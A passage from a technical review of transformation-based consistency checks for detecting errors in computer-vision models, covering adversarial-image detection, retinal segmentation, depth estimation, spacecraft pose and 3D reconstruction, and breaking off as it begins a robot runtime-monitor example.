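Feature movement was the best detector of attacked images, but it did worse than the softmax score on both collections of unfamiliar images. Success against attacks is therefore weak evidence that a check will detect unfamiliar data. The noise-only score, which had failed badly against attacks, beat the softmax score on house numbers in 39 of 42 runs. Kalita and Singh had not predicted this result, and it did not occur on CIFAR-100, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

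On house numbers, *iDECODe* scored 0.965, far above the 0.841 for consistency. The comparison isn't controlled, but two differences probably matter. *iDECODe* used a network trained specifically to recognise transformations, and its transformations included quarter turns and distortions, while Kalita and Singh made six mild changes and used only an ordinary classifier's outputs. The extra network may be worth training when the unfamiliar data are clearly different from the training data. The CIFAR-100 results give little reason to expect the same benefit when the differences are small.

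### Repairing an input

A loss of equivariance can also guide a repair. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* applies this idea mainly to segmentation, where a network's internal features form a map that one can rotate or resize along with the image. The method runs the network on eight transformed copies of the image, maps their features back and measures how similar they are to the original's. Low similarity suggests an attack. Instead of averaging over copies, the method repairs the image by making small, bounded changes to its pixels, step by step, until the features agree better. It then runs the network on the repaired image, with the weights unchanged.

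On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, average similarity was 0.694 for clean images and 0.448 for attacked ones. An attack reduced a standard network's segmentation score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, from 58.3 to 1.3 out of 100, and repair raised it to 30.8. Against the most effective informed attack, the repaired score was only 11.6.

Repair worsens results on unattacked images. On clean street scenes, it lowered the same network's score from 58.3 to 38.0 and increased the time per image from 0.016 to about 1.65 seconds. The researchers therefore suggest checking every image first and repairing only those that fail. The check took 0.17 seconds on their hardware, so if 5% of images failed, the average time per image would be about 0.27 seconds, including the original prediction.

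This arrangement requires similarity to differ between clean and attacked images, and on ImageNet it barely did. The average similarity was 0.539 for clean images and 0.538 for attacked ones, so a threshold on similarity would probably have detected very few attacks. Repair still raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 32.2% for a classifier already trained to resist attacks.

Better agreement did not fully restore performance, even where the gap was wide. Repaired Cityscapes images had an average similarity of 0.713, slightly higher than clean images, but the standard network recovered only about half of its original segmentation score.

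## Checks on pose, segmentation and depth

Two vessel maps, depth maps or poses can differ by any amount, whereas a label either changes or stays the same. Maps can also differ in some places and agree in others, so comparing them may show where a mistake is as well as that there is one. This only helps if the differences are largest where the model is wrong, which is often true for blood vessels in the retina. The results for depth are much weaker, and the best-documented use of rotated copies for pose is to average the predictions rather than to detect errors.

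### Handing doubtful pixels to a person

Maganti tested whether the variance across the retina network's six maps, made from mirror images and quarter turns, could be used to choose which pixels a person should review. The test used 20 photographs from DRIVE, a standard retinal collection. The main baseline was Monte Carlo dropout, with 30 runs per photograph.

The variance separated wrong pixels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for dropout and 0.833 for an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Maganti then compared three rules for choosing pixels: one threshold for all photographs, a fixed share of each photograph, and the product of uncertainty and low confidence.

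| Uncertainty score and rule | Pixels handed over | Error rate, all pixels | Error rate, remaining pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations, one threshold | 13.2% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Flips and rotations, fixed share | 25.0% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Flips and rotations, low confidence | 12.1% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Dropout, one threshold | 33.4% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Dropout, fixed share | 25.0% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
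| Dropout, low confidence | 10.9% | 6.6% | 3.4% |

In the second row, the pixels handed over contain about 85% of all the errors, but roughly 78% of those pixels are correct, so the reviewer would spend most of the time confirming good predictions. Handing over a quarter of a 512-by-512-pixel image also means reviewing some 65,000 pixels. The experiment involved no clinicians and didn't measure how well the variance picks out whole photographs or patients for review, although photographs with a higher average uncertainty tended to have worse segmentations.

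The lead over dropout may be only 0.04 rather than 0.16, because another table in the same paper gives dropout an AUROC of 0.838 for the same number of runs. The lack of a single-run baseline is a more serious problem. The paper lists one ordinary run at exactly 0.5, which suggests that Maganti gave it no uncertainty score instead of using its vessel probabilities. For classifiers, the confidence from one run was very hard to beat, and these results don't show whether the same is true of vessel segmentation.

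It is also unclear how well the variance works on unfamiliar photographs. Maganti reports AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.835 on two other retinal collections, close to the 0.850 on DRIVE in the same table. But the segmentation score listed with the 0.850 matches the score from the dropout runs, so all three AUROCs probably come from dropout.

### Mirror images and depth errors

Few studies seem to test disagreement on geometric outputs directly, and the clearest ones for depth use flips instead of rotations. In *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) used a network that had learned depth from unlabelled driving footage. They ran it on a street photograph and its mirror image, flipped the second depth map back and took the absolute difference between the two maps at each pixel.

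To test a score, they repeatedly removed the 2% of pixels it ranked as most doubtful and measured the average error of the rest, until few pixels remained. Removing pixels at random leaves the average error about the same, whereas a perfect ranking would remove the largest errors first. The table gives each score's gain over random removal as a percentage of the perfect ranking's gain, so guessing gets 0%. The percentages are for relative depth error and were calculated from the published areas.

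| Uncertainty score | Network trained on video from one camera | Network trained on stereo pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the mirror image | 21% | 36% |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 2% | 51% |
| Error estimate learned during training | 34% | 62% |
| Error estimate learned by imitating a first network | 46% | 61% |

The mirror-image check was better than guessing in both cases and worse than either learned estimate, but it works on any trained depth network, whereas the learned estimates require new training. Averaging the two depth maps from the same runs also lowered the relative error of the network trained on video from 9.0% to 8.8%.

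A more recent model gave a worse result. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) tested five uncertainty methods on DepthAnythingV2, a large pretrained depth model that they fine-tuned on each of four datasets. One method ran the model on the original image, a left–right flip and an upside-down flip, then computed the variance of the three predicted depths at each pixel.

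They called a pixel wrong if its predicted and true depths differed by a factor of 1.25 or more, and uncertain if its variance was above the median for that image. A score unrelated to the errors would mark about half of the wrong pixels as uncertain. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, the flip variance marked only 42–43% of them, depending on model size. Wrong depths were thus slightly more stable than correct ones. The other four methods did at least as well on this measure at every model size.

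On indoor scenes, the flip variance marked 60% of the wrong pixels, while the best method marked 83–91%. In the best method, the model was trained to output a variance along with each depth, so it needed only one run. With the smallest model, that run took 12.9 milliseconds, compared with 40.0 for the three versions.

The upside-down copy is a likely cause of the trouble on streets. The further training included left–right flips but no upside-down ones, so inverted streets were unfamiliar. Errors shared by every version, such as placing the whole scene too far away, may also have contributed. On aerial photographs, which have no fixed "up", the smallest model's flip variance marked 65% of the wrong pixels. This fits the first explanation, but the street and aerial collections differ in many other ways.

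Landgraf and colleagues also averaged the three depth maps to make a new prediction. On Cityscapes, this reduced the largest model's root mean squared error from 6.7 to 5.3 metres, even though the same three runs gave a misleading indication of where the depth map was wrong.

Depth research has also used rotation, though less directly. *Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022) treats the depth map predicted from a transformed copy of the image as a stand-in for the correct answer. It computes the squared difference between this map and the one predicted from the original image, then uses the size of that difference's gradient with respect to the network's internal features as the uncertainty score. A small difference can therefore still produce a high score if the predicted depth is sensitive to those features. The paper compares flips, rotations by several angles,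 grey-scale conversion and added noise as ways to make the transformed copy. With flips, the score achieved about 30% of the possible gain on indoor images.

Unsurprisingly, the true depth map worked better as a reference than any transformed copy, which shows that the choice of reference limits the method. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) uses the horizontal flip by default and keeps rotation as an option.

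Object detectors need tests of their own, because a detector can lose an object completely in one copy, which a depth model cannot do.

### Four views of a spacecraft

Church and Nikolian trained keypoint networks on rendered images of the SPEED+ satellite and tested them on the photographs of the mockup. They used the pretrained vision model DINOv3 in two sizes, with 300 million and 840 million parameters. LoRA and DoRA adapt such a model by training small additions while keeping its original weights fixed. The rank sets the size of those additions.

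The four-view results come from averaging the keypoint maps, giving more weight to those with higher peaks, and don't use a disagreement score. Each table cell gives the one-view result, then the four-view result. A flip is a rotation error above 30 degrees, often because the predicted pose is the mirror image of the true one on this nearly symmetric satellite.

| Model | Mean error, diffuse light | Flips, diffuse light | Mean error, harsh lamp | Flips, harsh lamp |
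|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M, LoRA, rank 16 | 1.90° → 1.72° | 0.43% → 0.49% | 2.26° → 2.01° | 0.47% → 0.32% |
| 300M, DoRA, rank 16 | 1.79° → 1.59° | 0.33% → 0.30% | 2.35° → 2.15° | 0.36% → 0.39% |
| 300M, LoRA, rank 64 | 1.46° → 1.35° | 0.19% → 0.18% | 1.94° → 1.71° | 0.32% → 0.21% |
| 840M, LoRA, rank 16 | 1.34° → 1.20° | 0.13% → 0.12% | 1.84° → 1.67° | 0.21% → 0.18% |
| 840M, LoRA, rank 64 | 1.41° → 1.20° | 0.19% → 0.09% | 1.77° → 1.49° | 0.29% → 0.14% |

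The mean error fell in all ten comparisons, but flips became more common in two of them. The increases amount to only a few photographs, so they are weak evidence that averaging causes flips. Most of the decreases are just as small. The largest improvement, in the last row, comes from a single training run. Averaged over three runs of that model, the flip rate under the lamp fell only from 0.29% to 0.24%. Adding rotated views to ensembles of three 840M models left the flip rate unchanged in one lighting condition at each rank.

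A flip can survive the averaging if one confident view outweighs several less confident ones. Suppose three views place an antenna tip correctly, with peaks of 0.3, and a fourth places it on the wrong side, with a peak of 0.9. If the peaks also serve as weights, the averaged map has a height of 0.15 at the correct position and 0.45 at the wrong one.

Running the extra views is slow on a small computer. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX drawing about 32 watts, the 840M model took 133.8 milliseconds for one view and 501.9 for a batch of four, or roughly seven images per second versus two. At about 11 watts, the times rose to 0.42 and 1.63 seconds. These times cover only the network, not preparing the crops, merging the maps or solving for the pose.

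### Rejecting frames from one view

Church and Nikolian also tested whether the system could withhold poses that were likely to be wrong. They ranked the frames by the average height of the keypoint peaks in a single view, without using the rotated copies.

The peaks were a good indicator of flips. For the 300M model in diffuse light, the median score was 0.90 for frames without a flip and 0.39 for flipped ones. Unlike Dolgov's cones, which had the same width for every photograph, these peaks are lower when an image is hard. Withholding the 2% of frames with the lowest scores reduced the flip rate from 0.43% to 0.09% in diffuse light and from 0.47% to 0.07% under the lamp. The 840M model had no flips left after the same cut. Church and Nikolian chose these cuts after seeing the results, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

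Based on the 300M model's figures, only about a fifth of the withheld frames, the 2% with the lowest confidence, were flips. Some flips had higher confidence, and removing every flip required withholding 10% of the frames. A rotation check would be worth running if it caught these more confident flips, or caught the low-confidence ones with fewer false alarms.

Church and Nikolian did not measure the angles between the four poses, so their results don't settle this. Anyone who already runs the four views could settle it with little extra work by comparing the AUROC of the largest angle with that of the single-view peaks. The Cityscapes result shows that good accuracy from averaging cannot replace this test.

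A simpler check on the solved distance to the satellite caught only one flip in each lighting condition, because the other flipped poses had plausible distances.

### Do the keypoints fit one rigid object?

Keypoints also allow a consistency check that doesn't require transforming the image. A pose has six unknowns, three for rotation and three for position. Eleven keypoints give 22 image coordinates, far more than are needed to solve for the pose, and the object's rigidity restricts where they can lie relative to one another. If the network misplaces one corner of a box, no pose will fit all the corners well.

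Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, turned this into a failure detector. It works in four steps.

1. Predict the keypoints and solve for the pose.
2. Project the object's known 3D keypoints back into the image using that pose, and measure how far each lands from its prediction.
3. Measure the distances between all pairs of predicted keypoints. Multiply these and the distances from step 2 by the object's estimated distance from the camera, since distant objects look smaller.
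4. Feed these numbers and the network's confidence in each keypoint into a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the rotation error exceeds 5 degrees.

Chan tested the detector on LINEMOD Occluded, 1,214 images in which eight objects partly hide one another. Chan trained each regression on a fifth of the images and tested it on the rest. The detector's average AUROC was 0.830, compared with 0.663 for a baseline that used only the least certain keypoint. Another baseline drew a circle around each keypoint by the conformal method, sampled possible poses from the circles and trained a regression on how much the poses varied. It reached 0.712. For errors above 10 degrees, the three figures were 0.905, 0.796 and 0.819.

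Geometry accounts for less of the improvement than these comparisons suggest. A regression trained only on the keypoint confidences reached 0.798 at the 5-degree limit, so most of the gain over the first baseline came from using every confidence value and learning how to weight them. Geometry added the last 0.032. The pairwise distances alone reached 0.786, so geometry was informative by itself, but it overlapped heavily with confidence. Kalita and Singh found a similar overlap between stability and the softmax score in classifiers.

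Chan also ran the keypoint network a second time, on a computer-generated image of the object in its estimated pose. The measures based on this image reached an AUROC of only 0.732. Adding them and a comparison of the object's outlines to the full set of features lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.827. If all the keypoints fit the same wrong pose, the second run may confirm it, because the image is generated from that pose.

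The version without generated images took 374 milliseconds per image, compared with 330 for the first baseline. This is much faster than running the network on rotated copies. However, the regression needs labelled images from where the system will be used (about 240 in this experiment), which a spacecraft approaching its target does not have. The geometric test also misses a mirrored pose if all the keypoints move to matching places on a symmetric object.

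### Failure signals inside a 3D model

In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) looked for signs of failure in the internal features of VGGT, a model that takes two or more photographs of a scene and estimates the camera poses and 3D structure in one run. It gives confidence values for individual points but none for the camera poses.

Their main test used 903 difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate. If the relative pose of two cameras is known, the match for any point in one photograph must lie on a particular line in the other. The researchers measured how far hand-marked points lay from the lines that VGGT's poses implied. They counted a pair as a failure if the median distance exceeded 50 pixels, and 35% of pairs failed.

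They trained a linear probe (logistic regression) on the unchanged model's features to predict these failures. On kinds of scene absent from its training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's own point confidence and 0.777 for a classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs. Of the half of the pairs with the highest confidence, 12% still failed. Within that half, the probe's AUROC was 0.900, compared with 0.699 for confidence. These failures are the kind of confident error a transformation check is meant to find, and the probe predicted them without a second run of the model.

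One of the internal measures, the similarity between VGGT's features for the two photographs, did not need failure labels. In the last layers, this similarity was lower when the pose was wrong, and it alone gave an AUROC of 0.837. The measure worked less well in another 3D model, π³, where the best layer reached only 0.687. Comparing the features resembles a transformation check, except that the second view is a real photograph. Srinivasan and Nordström also cite ReVar3R, which does alter the inputs of an unchanged 3D model, but it estimates the uncertainty of individual points, not of camera poses.

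The trained probe worked on new photographs only for some kinds of error. On pictures of landmarks, it detected rotation errors above 15 degrees with an AUROC of 0.975, although there were only 22 such errors. On indoor scenes, almost all the large pose errors were in the direction of camera movement, mostly between photographs taken close together. For these, the probe scored 0.442, worse than guessing. A new probe trained on indoor failures reached 0.910, so the features contained the information needed to detect these errors, but the first probe had learned to recognise a different kind of failure.

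## Mistakes that survive the transformation

A transformation check compares two outputs, so it misses any error that appears in both. Whether an error repeats depends on its cause. Blurring exposed mistakes on noisy photographs because it removed some of the noise that caused them. Many other causes persist through blurring, mirroring and rotation.

### An object that looks the same from behind

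The Enhanced Cygnus is a barrel-shaped cargo spacecraft that looks almost the same after a half turn about the barrel's axis. The main clue to its orientation is whether two logos are visible. In *Real-Time, Flight-Ready, Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Pose Estimation Using Monocular Imagery*, Black, Shankar and colleagues (2021) trained a keypoint network on rendered images of the spacecraft and tested it on 540 photographs of the real one in orbit.

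Their system also checks for bad pose estimates. It draws the spacecraft's outline in the estimated pose, blacks out everything in the image outside that outline and passes the result to a second network, which predicts the average keypoint error. The system rejects the pose if the predicted error exceeds 20 pixels.

| Poses included | Mean position error | Mean rotation error | Mean rotation error if a half turn counts as correct |
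|---|---|---|---|
| All | 112.8 m | 35.3° | 12.0° |
| After rejecting 16% | 10.9 m | 29.9° | 8.4° |

Rejection reduced the mean position error by 90% but the mean rotation error by only 15%. Counting a half-turn error as correct lowers the mean rotation error of the accepted poses by 21.5°. This can lower the error for a single photograph by at most 180°, so at least 12% of the accepted poses must have been closer to the half-turned orientation than to the true one.

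Black and colleagues explain that the network sometimes misses the subtle features that distinguish the two orientations because the 3D model used to make its training images was imperfect. The flipped spacecraft also has nearly the same outline as the real one, so the picture given to the second network presumably looks like a good estimate. Rejection worked much better on rendered test images, which came from the same 3D model as the training images, and lowered their mean rotation error from 26.0° to 6.5°.

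The pose notation shows what a rotation check would make of these flips. Let *S* be the half turn about the barrel in the spacecraft's own coordinates. If the correct rotation is *R*, the flipped one is *RS*. Rotating the image by θ changes the correct rotation to *R*z(θ)*R*, and a network that repeats its mistake returns *R*z(θ)*RS*. The back-transformation then gives

*R*z(−θ)*R*z(θ)*RS* = *RS*

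This is the prediction for the original image, so the disagreement is zero at every angle θ. The actual error is *d*(*RS*, *R*) = arccos((trace(*S*) − 1) / 2), which is 180° because every half turn has a trace of −1. The position doesn't reveal the mistake either, because a half turn about an axis through the object's origin leaves *t* unchanged.

If the network flips only one of the two versions, the poses differ by 180° and the check catches the error. If we run the network on four quarter turns and it effectively picks between the two orientations at random each time, all four poses agree on the wrong one in only one case out of 16. But if the network misses the logos and defaults to the same orientation each time, the four poses always agree, even when they are wrong.

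Black and colleagues did not compare predictions across rotations, so their results don't show which of these happens. For the SPEED+ satellite, averaging Church and Nikolian's four rotated views generally left most of the flips in place. This is weak evidence that the flips were not independent across views, because averaging should have removed most independent flips unless the flipped views had much higher confidence than the others.

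A quarter turn doesn't change the size or sharpness of the logos. A more promising test would enlarge the part of the hull where a logo should be. The spacecraft is up to 744 pixels across in the photographs, but the network receives a picture of only 224 by 224 pixels, so some photographs contain detail that the network never receives. To design this test, an engineer must already know about the symmetry and where the logos are.

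### Training data with the wrong proportions

Kalita and Singh found many stable errors in the classification of retinal scans. One of the four classes was drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and normal retinas 47%, but each class made up a quarter of the test set. A frozen ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers.

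A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. In an ideal classifier, apart from a constant shared by all classes, the logit for class *j* is

*z*ⱼ = ln *P*(image | class *j*) + ln *P*(class *j* in the training data)

Suppose a scan's appearance is three times as probable for drusen as for a normal retina. If the two classes were equally common, the odds would be 3 to 1 for drusen. But normal retinas are 5.9 times as common in the training data, so the classifier favours "normal" by about 2 to 1. Blurring or rotating the scan can change only the 3-to-1 ratio. The 5.9-to-1 ratio is the same for every image, so it pushes every copy towards "normal".

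The remedy is to subtract the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from its logit and add the logarithm of its share of the test data. Here, the drusen logit rises by 1.14 and the normal logit falls by 0.64. Kalita and Singh applied this correction in 33 runs across several networks and training methods, and the average share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%.

Kalita and Singh also measured the gap between each model's accuracy and its mean consistency score. The frozen ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.63 and a consistency score of 0.93, a gap of −0.30, which indicates that many of its predictions were wrong but stable. Over all 33 runs, the correction narrowed the mean gap from −0.264 to −0.162, or by about 40%, when it used the true test proportions. When they estimated the proportions from unlabelled test images, the gap narrowed by only about 15%.

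To test whether skewed data can cause such errors, one experiment created the same skew in CIFAR-10 by removing most of the bird and cat pictures from the training data. The test set had equal numbers of every class.

| Bird and cat training images kept | Birds and cats recognised | Label stability for birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
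| 10% | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

In the last row, the network missed 91% of the birds and cats, yet its answer for them stayed the same 82% of the time after a mild alteration. This is strong evidence that skewed proportions can produce stable errors.

They do not account for all the stable errors on the retinal scans. Kalita and Singh considered whether features learned from ordinary photographs were also to blame. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206, and at equal accuracy its gap was slightly larger than the frozen network's (−0.331 against −0.308). Unsuitable features are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

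Altering a single scan won't reveal a bias caused by the proportions of the training data, but a large group of predictions can. If a classifier reports drusen in 3% of scans at a clinic where a quarter of the patients have them, it must be missing most cases, even if each answer stays the same when the scan is altered. This check only works if the clinic knows roughly what share of its patients have drusen.

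### One picture, several possible scenes

The Cygnus network missed evidence that was often present in the photograph, but some photographs contain no such evidence. The same picture of a corridor could come from a real corridor behind a doorway, a reflection in a mirror or an image on a screen. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) studies depth estimation in such cases. The goal is to estimate the distance to the first physical surface, meaning the nearest one that would stop a probe. If the corridor is on a screen, that surface is the screen.

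If two scenes with different depths produce the same image *x*, every rotated, mirrored or blurred copy *Tx* is also the same for both. The network therefore gives the same outputs for both scenes, and any disagreement score computed from those outputs is the same too. The network's depth estimate must be wrong for at least one of the scenes, and no transformation of the image can show which, however good the network is.

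Real pictures usually contain some clue, such as the edge of a poster or the frame of a monitor, but depth networks often make the mistake anyway. Karim and colleagues tested twelve networks on 404 photographs of printed sheets, posters and monitors. They counted a network as fooled when its typical relative error was larger inside the picture or screen than outside it, which happened in 33.4% of the photographs on average. On 123 photographs of real mirrors, the networks placed the surface behind the glass 36.9% of the time.

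The researchers tested whether disagreement between predictions could reveal when a network had been fooled. One score compared a network's depth maps for the left and right images from a stereo camera, taken from viewpoints 63 millimetres apart. Another measured the spread among the twelve networks' predictions for the same image.

| Photographs | AUROC, left and right images | AUROC, twelve networks |
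|---|---|---|
| Printed sheets | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Posters | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Both scores did only slightly better than guessing. A realistic picture of a room presumably still looks like a real room from six centimetres to the side, and many networks mistake it for one. A rotated copy of an image adds no new information about the scene, so it seems unlikely to do better than the stereo comparison, which used a real second view.

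The AUROCs fell further, to 0.378 for the stereo comparison and 0.440 for the spread, when the researchers pooled different kinds of scene, leaving out only photographs with a monitor in just part of the frame. Kinds of scene can differ both in how often networks fail and in how much their predictions usually vary, so a threshold that works weakly on posters can mislead on a mixture.

A classifier that combined several measurements, including disagreement between transformed copies, did better, but it needed labelled failures for training. It reached about 0.70 on unseen scenes for both sheets and posters, which is still modest.

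### Views with the same blind spot

Many real views do not help if they all show the same part of the scene. In *Sharper Frames, Worse Rooms*, Dadajonov and Umarhojiyev (2026) studied MapAnything, a network that reconstructs a room in 3D from several video frames at once. They filmed nine rooms with a phone, took 200 frames from each video and compared ways of choosing which 16 to give the network.

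Choosing the sharpest frames gave the worst results, with an average error of 27.8% in the room's dimensions, compared with 11.4% for random frames and 6.3% for evenly spaced ones. Frames tend to be sharp when the camera moves slowly, so the sharpest ones often show nearly the same view. In one bedroom, they missed 192 degrees of the room.

The researchers then varied the spread and sharpness of the views separately. The network's consistency score measures how well the depth predictions from different views agree where the views overlap.

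| Chosen frames | Average error | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out, sharp | 11.0% | 0.444 |
| Spread out, blurry | 15.4% | 0.363 |
| Clustered, sharp | 32.4% | 0.669 |
| Clustered, blurry | 43.5% | 0.674 |

Clustered views produced the largest errors and the highest consistency scores. Within each of the nine rooms, consistency rose with error, with an average rank correlation of 0.53 (0 means no relation and 1 means the rankings match exactly). Some reconstructions were plainly impossible as rooms, including slabs less than 0.9 metres wide. Among rooms that produced both these and other reconstructions, the impossible ones had an average consistency score of 0.710, compared with 0.505 for the others.

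Clustered views show the same wall from similar angles, so their depth predictions agree easily. The score covers only regions that several views share, so a wall that none of them shows does not affect it.

The inverted relation between consistency and error comes mainly from comparing clustered frames with spread-out ones. Among the spread-out selections, the blurry frames had a larger average error and a lower consistency score, as one would hope. So the score might still be useful once a system has made sure its views cover the room.

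Coverage is easier to measure than correctness. Dadajonov and Umarhojiyev estimated the camera's direction from the motion between frames, and in eight of the nine videos this estimate followed the direction recovered from a full reconstruction reasonably well. A system could use the estimate to request a frame that faces an unseen part of the room. In the four rooms where they varied the number of frames, using more also reduced the difference in error between clustered and spread-out selections, from 21 percentage points with 16 frames to 10.5 with 48.

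These errors are measured against the network's own reconstruction from all 200 frames, which may itself be wrong. To check its stability, the researchers reconstructed each room twice, from separate halves of the 200 frames. In three rooms the two results differed by only 0.3% to 1.1%, but tape measurements showed that the full reconstructions of these rooms were off by 8% to 12%. The bedroom measured 3.39 by 3.39 metres, but the network reconstructed it as 3.94 by 3.63. Three rooms are a small sample, but they show that two well-covered reconstructions can agree within about 1% and still be wrong by about 10%.

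### Networks trained to agree

Data augmentation can also make mistakes consistent across transformations. Training on transformed copies can teach a network to give the right answer to all of them. But the network may also learn to ignore the transformation in general, and then give the same wrong answer to every copy of an unfamiliar image.

In the earlier invented example, mirroring flipped 60% of a model's 50 wrong predictions and 5% of its 950 correct ones, so the check flagged 30 errors and about 48 correct predictions. Suppose that after training with mirrored copies, the model still makes 50 mistakes, but mirroring flips only 20% of the wrong predictions and 1% of the correct ones. The check then flags 10 errors and about 10 correct predictions. A flagged prediction is now more likely to be wrong, but the check misses 40 errors instead of 20.

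The size of this effect is uncertain. Bahat and colleagues found that training with mirrored images made no meaningful difference to error detection on CIFAR-10. Kalita and Singh did not study augmentation, but their retinal experiments show that training can change stability without changing accuracy much. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch was 75.3% accurate and kept its label on 95.3% of altered copies. The same architecture, pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on the scans, was 74.2% accurate and kept its label on only 87.7%.

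Equivariant architectures enforce such agreement by design. Berman and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a built-in symmetry can relate to the data. A digit classifier that ignores half turns illustrates all of them:

- The symmetry is correct for an 8, which is still an 8 upside down.
- It is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9.
- It is extrinsic for a 4 if upside-down 4s never occur in the data. The classifier must then treat a real image and one it will never meet in the same way, which may help or harm its accuracy.

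A half-turn check finds no disagreement in any of these cases, so it cannot tell a helpful symmetry from a harmful one.

A model with a false invariance gives the same answer to all transformed versions of an input, even though their correct answers differ. For numerical outputs, its mean squared error over those versions is at least the variance of the correct answers. It reaches this minimum when its answer is their average.

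A steering model whose output ignores mirroring gives the same angle for a bend and its mirror image. Suppose a bend to the right requires +10 degrees and its mirror image requires −10. If both are equally common, the single angle with the lowest average squared error is 0, which has a squared error of 100 on each bend and sends the car straight on at both. A consistency check will show perfect agreement whether the engineer wrongly expects the angle to stay the same or correctly expects its sign to reverse, because reversing the sign of 0 still gives 0.

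Berman and colleagues extend such bounds to calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. They group inputs by the model's confidence and apply the error bounds within each group. The earlier shape is a 6 in 70% of cases and an upside-down 9 in the rest, so a confidence of 95% would be at least 25 percentage points too high.

A confidence of 70% would be accurate on average but misleading. It would suggest that the digits themselves are unclear, when each is easy to read the right way up and the model has discarded the orientation. Berman and colleagues found that mismatched symmetry made it harder for models to separate their own limitations from noise in the data.

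One precaution is to check a network with a transformation that its designers neither built into it nor used in training, although this will cause more false alarms because the transformed inputs are less like the training data.

### Moving the camera

Consistency checks can still expose an error when the transformation changes its cause. For example, when a system mistakes a poster of a room for a real room, a new viewpoint reveals the mistake.

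When a camera with a focal length of *f* pixels moves sideways by a distance *B* between two photographs, a point at depth *Z* shifts by about *fB*/*Z* pixels. With a focal length of 800 pixels and a movement of 10 centimetres, a chair 2 metres away in a real room shifts by 40 pixels and a wall 4 metres away shifts by 20. If the chair and wall are instead printed on a poster that faces the camera from 3 metres away, both shift by about 27 pixels. A perception system can therefore tell the poster from the room by comparing the two photographs.

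Karim and colleagues built this idea into a system called Intervene3D.

1. Run the depth network once, on the first photograph.
2. List the possible explanations, such as a real scene, a flat panel or a mirror.
3. For each explanation and each available camera movement, predict how the image will change.
4. Choose the movement that best separates the two explanations that are hardest to tell apart.
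5. Move the camera, take the second photograph and keep the explanation that fits it best.
6. Decline to answer if no available movement can separate the explanations that remain.

Intervene3D compares the shifts in the photographs with those that each explanation predicts. It never runs the depth network on the second photograph. Doing so and comparing the two depth maps would be the same stereo check that barely beat guessing, because the network can misread the poster both times.

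The researchers tested this on real scenes, using photographs taken from several positions and considering two explanations, a real scene or a flat panel. They examined 135 sheets and posters with each of the twelve networks. The median error in the distance to the surface fell from 4.35% to 2.98%, although the answer became worse in 9.3% of cases. In the 663 cases where the two explanations placed the surface more than 2% apart, the system chose correctly 64.4% of the time. Each of its wrong choices accepted the depicted scene as real. Imprecise estimates of the camera positions were probably part of the reason for these mistakes.

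The size of the movement matters. To separate points at depths *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ by more than δ pixels, the camera must move by more than

*B* = δ / (*f* × |1/*Z*₁ − 1/*Z*₂|)

For the chair and the wall, a difference of one pixel requires viewpoints 5 millimetres apart. For objects 4.0 and 4.2 metres away, the viewpoints must be about 10.5 centimetres apart. With a stereo camera, whose viewpoints are fixed 63 millimetres apart, Intervene3D gave no answer in 69.8% of cases, but it made the surface estimate worse in only 0.8%.

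The direction of movement matters too, especially for mirrors. A flat mirror and a doorway of the same shape produce identical shifts, so a system can tell them apart only by the reflection of the camera or its operator. In one hand-held recording, the researchers attached a small light to the camera and looked for its reflection. The system identified the mirror in 87.7% of cases when it chose the movement, compared with 33.3% for random movements.

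Without a cue such as the operator's reflection, no movement is enough to reveal the mistake. On video of mirrors in 30 indoor scenes, where the researchers had no record of the operator's reflection, the system declined to answer in 75.8% of cases. It reported 5.0% of surfaces with an error above 10%, compared with 35.3% for the depth networks alone, and the whole improvement came from declining to answer. A display that adjusts its picture to the viewer's position can also remain indistinguishable from a real scene.

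To choose a useful movement, an engineer therefore needs to know the plausible explanations, which movements the camera can make, and what size of difference it can measure reliably. The real-scene tests also supplied the outline of each suspicious region and reference depths outside it. A robot would have to obtain both itself, perhaps from another sensor.

An incomplete list of explanations can produce a new confident error. In simulations with exact measurements, the system gave a wrong explanation for 56.8% of strongly curved mirrors, which were not on its list. Rejecting every case where the best explanation missed by more than 2 pixels reduced this to 12.4%. The same test hardly helped with water-like surfaces that both reflect and transmit light, because one of the listed explanations, usually the flat mirror, fitted about 96% of them within 2 pixels.

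## How robots use consistency checks while running

A robot with a movable camera can take a second look, but it first needs a sign that something is wrong. A runtime monitor provides this by checking the system as it operates and raising an alarm or triggering a fallback when it detects a problem. Unlike checks in the experiments on fixed sets of images, the monitor's checks must finish before the robot acts, and its false alarms add up for as long as the robot runs.

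### From one frame to a fallback

A warehouse robot might drive at 1 metre per second and record 10 frames a second, with a detector that needs 40 milliseconds per image and a monitor that uses mirror images to check the detector's consistency.

1. Predict. The detector finds nobody in the frame, so the robot keeps driving.
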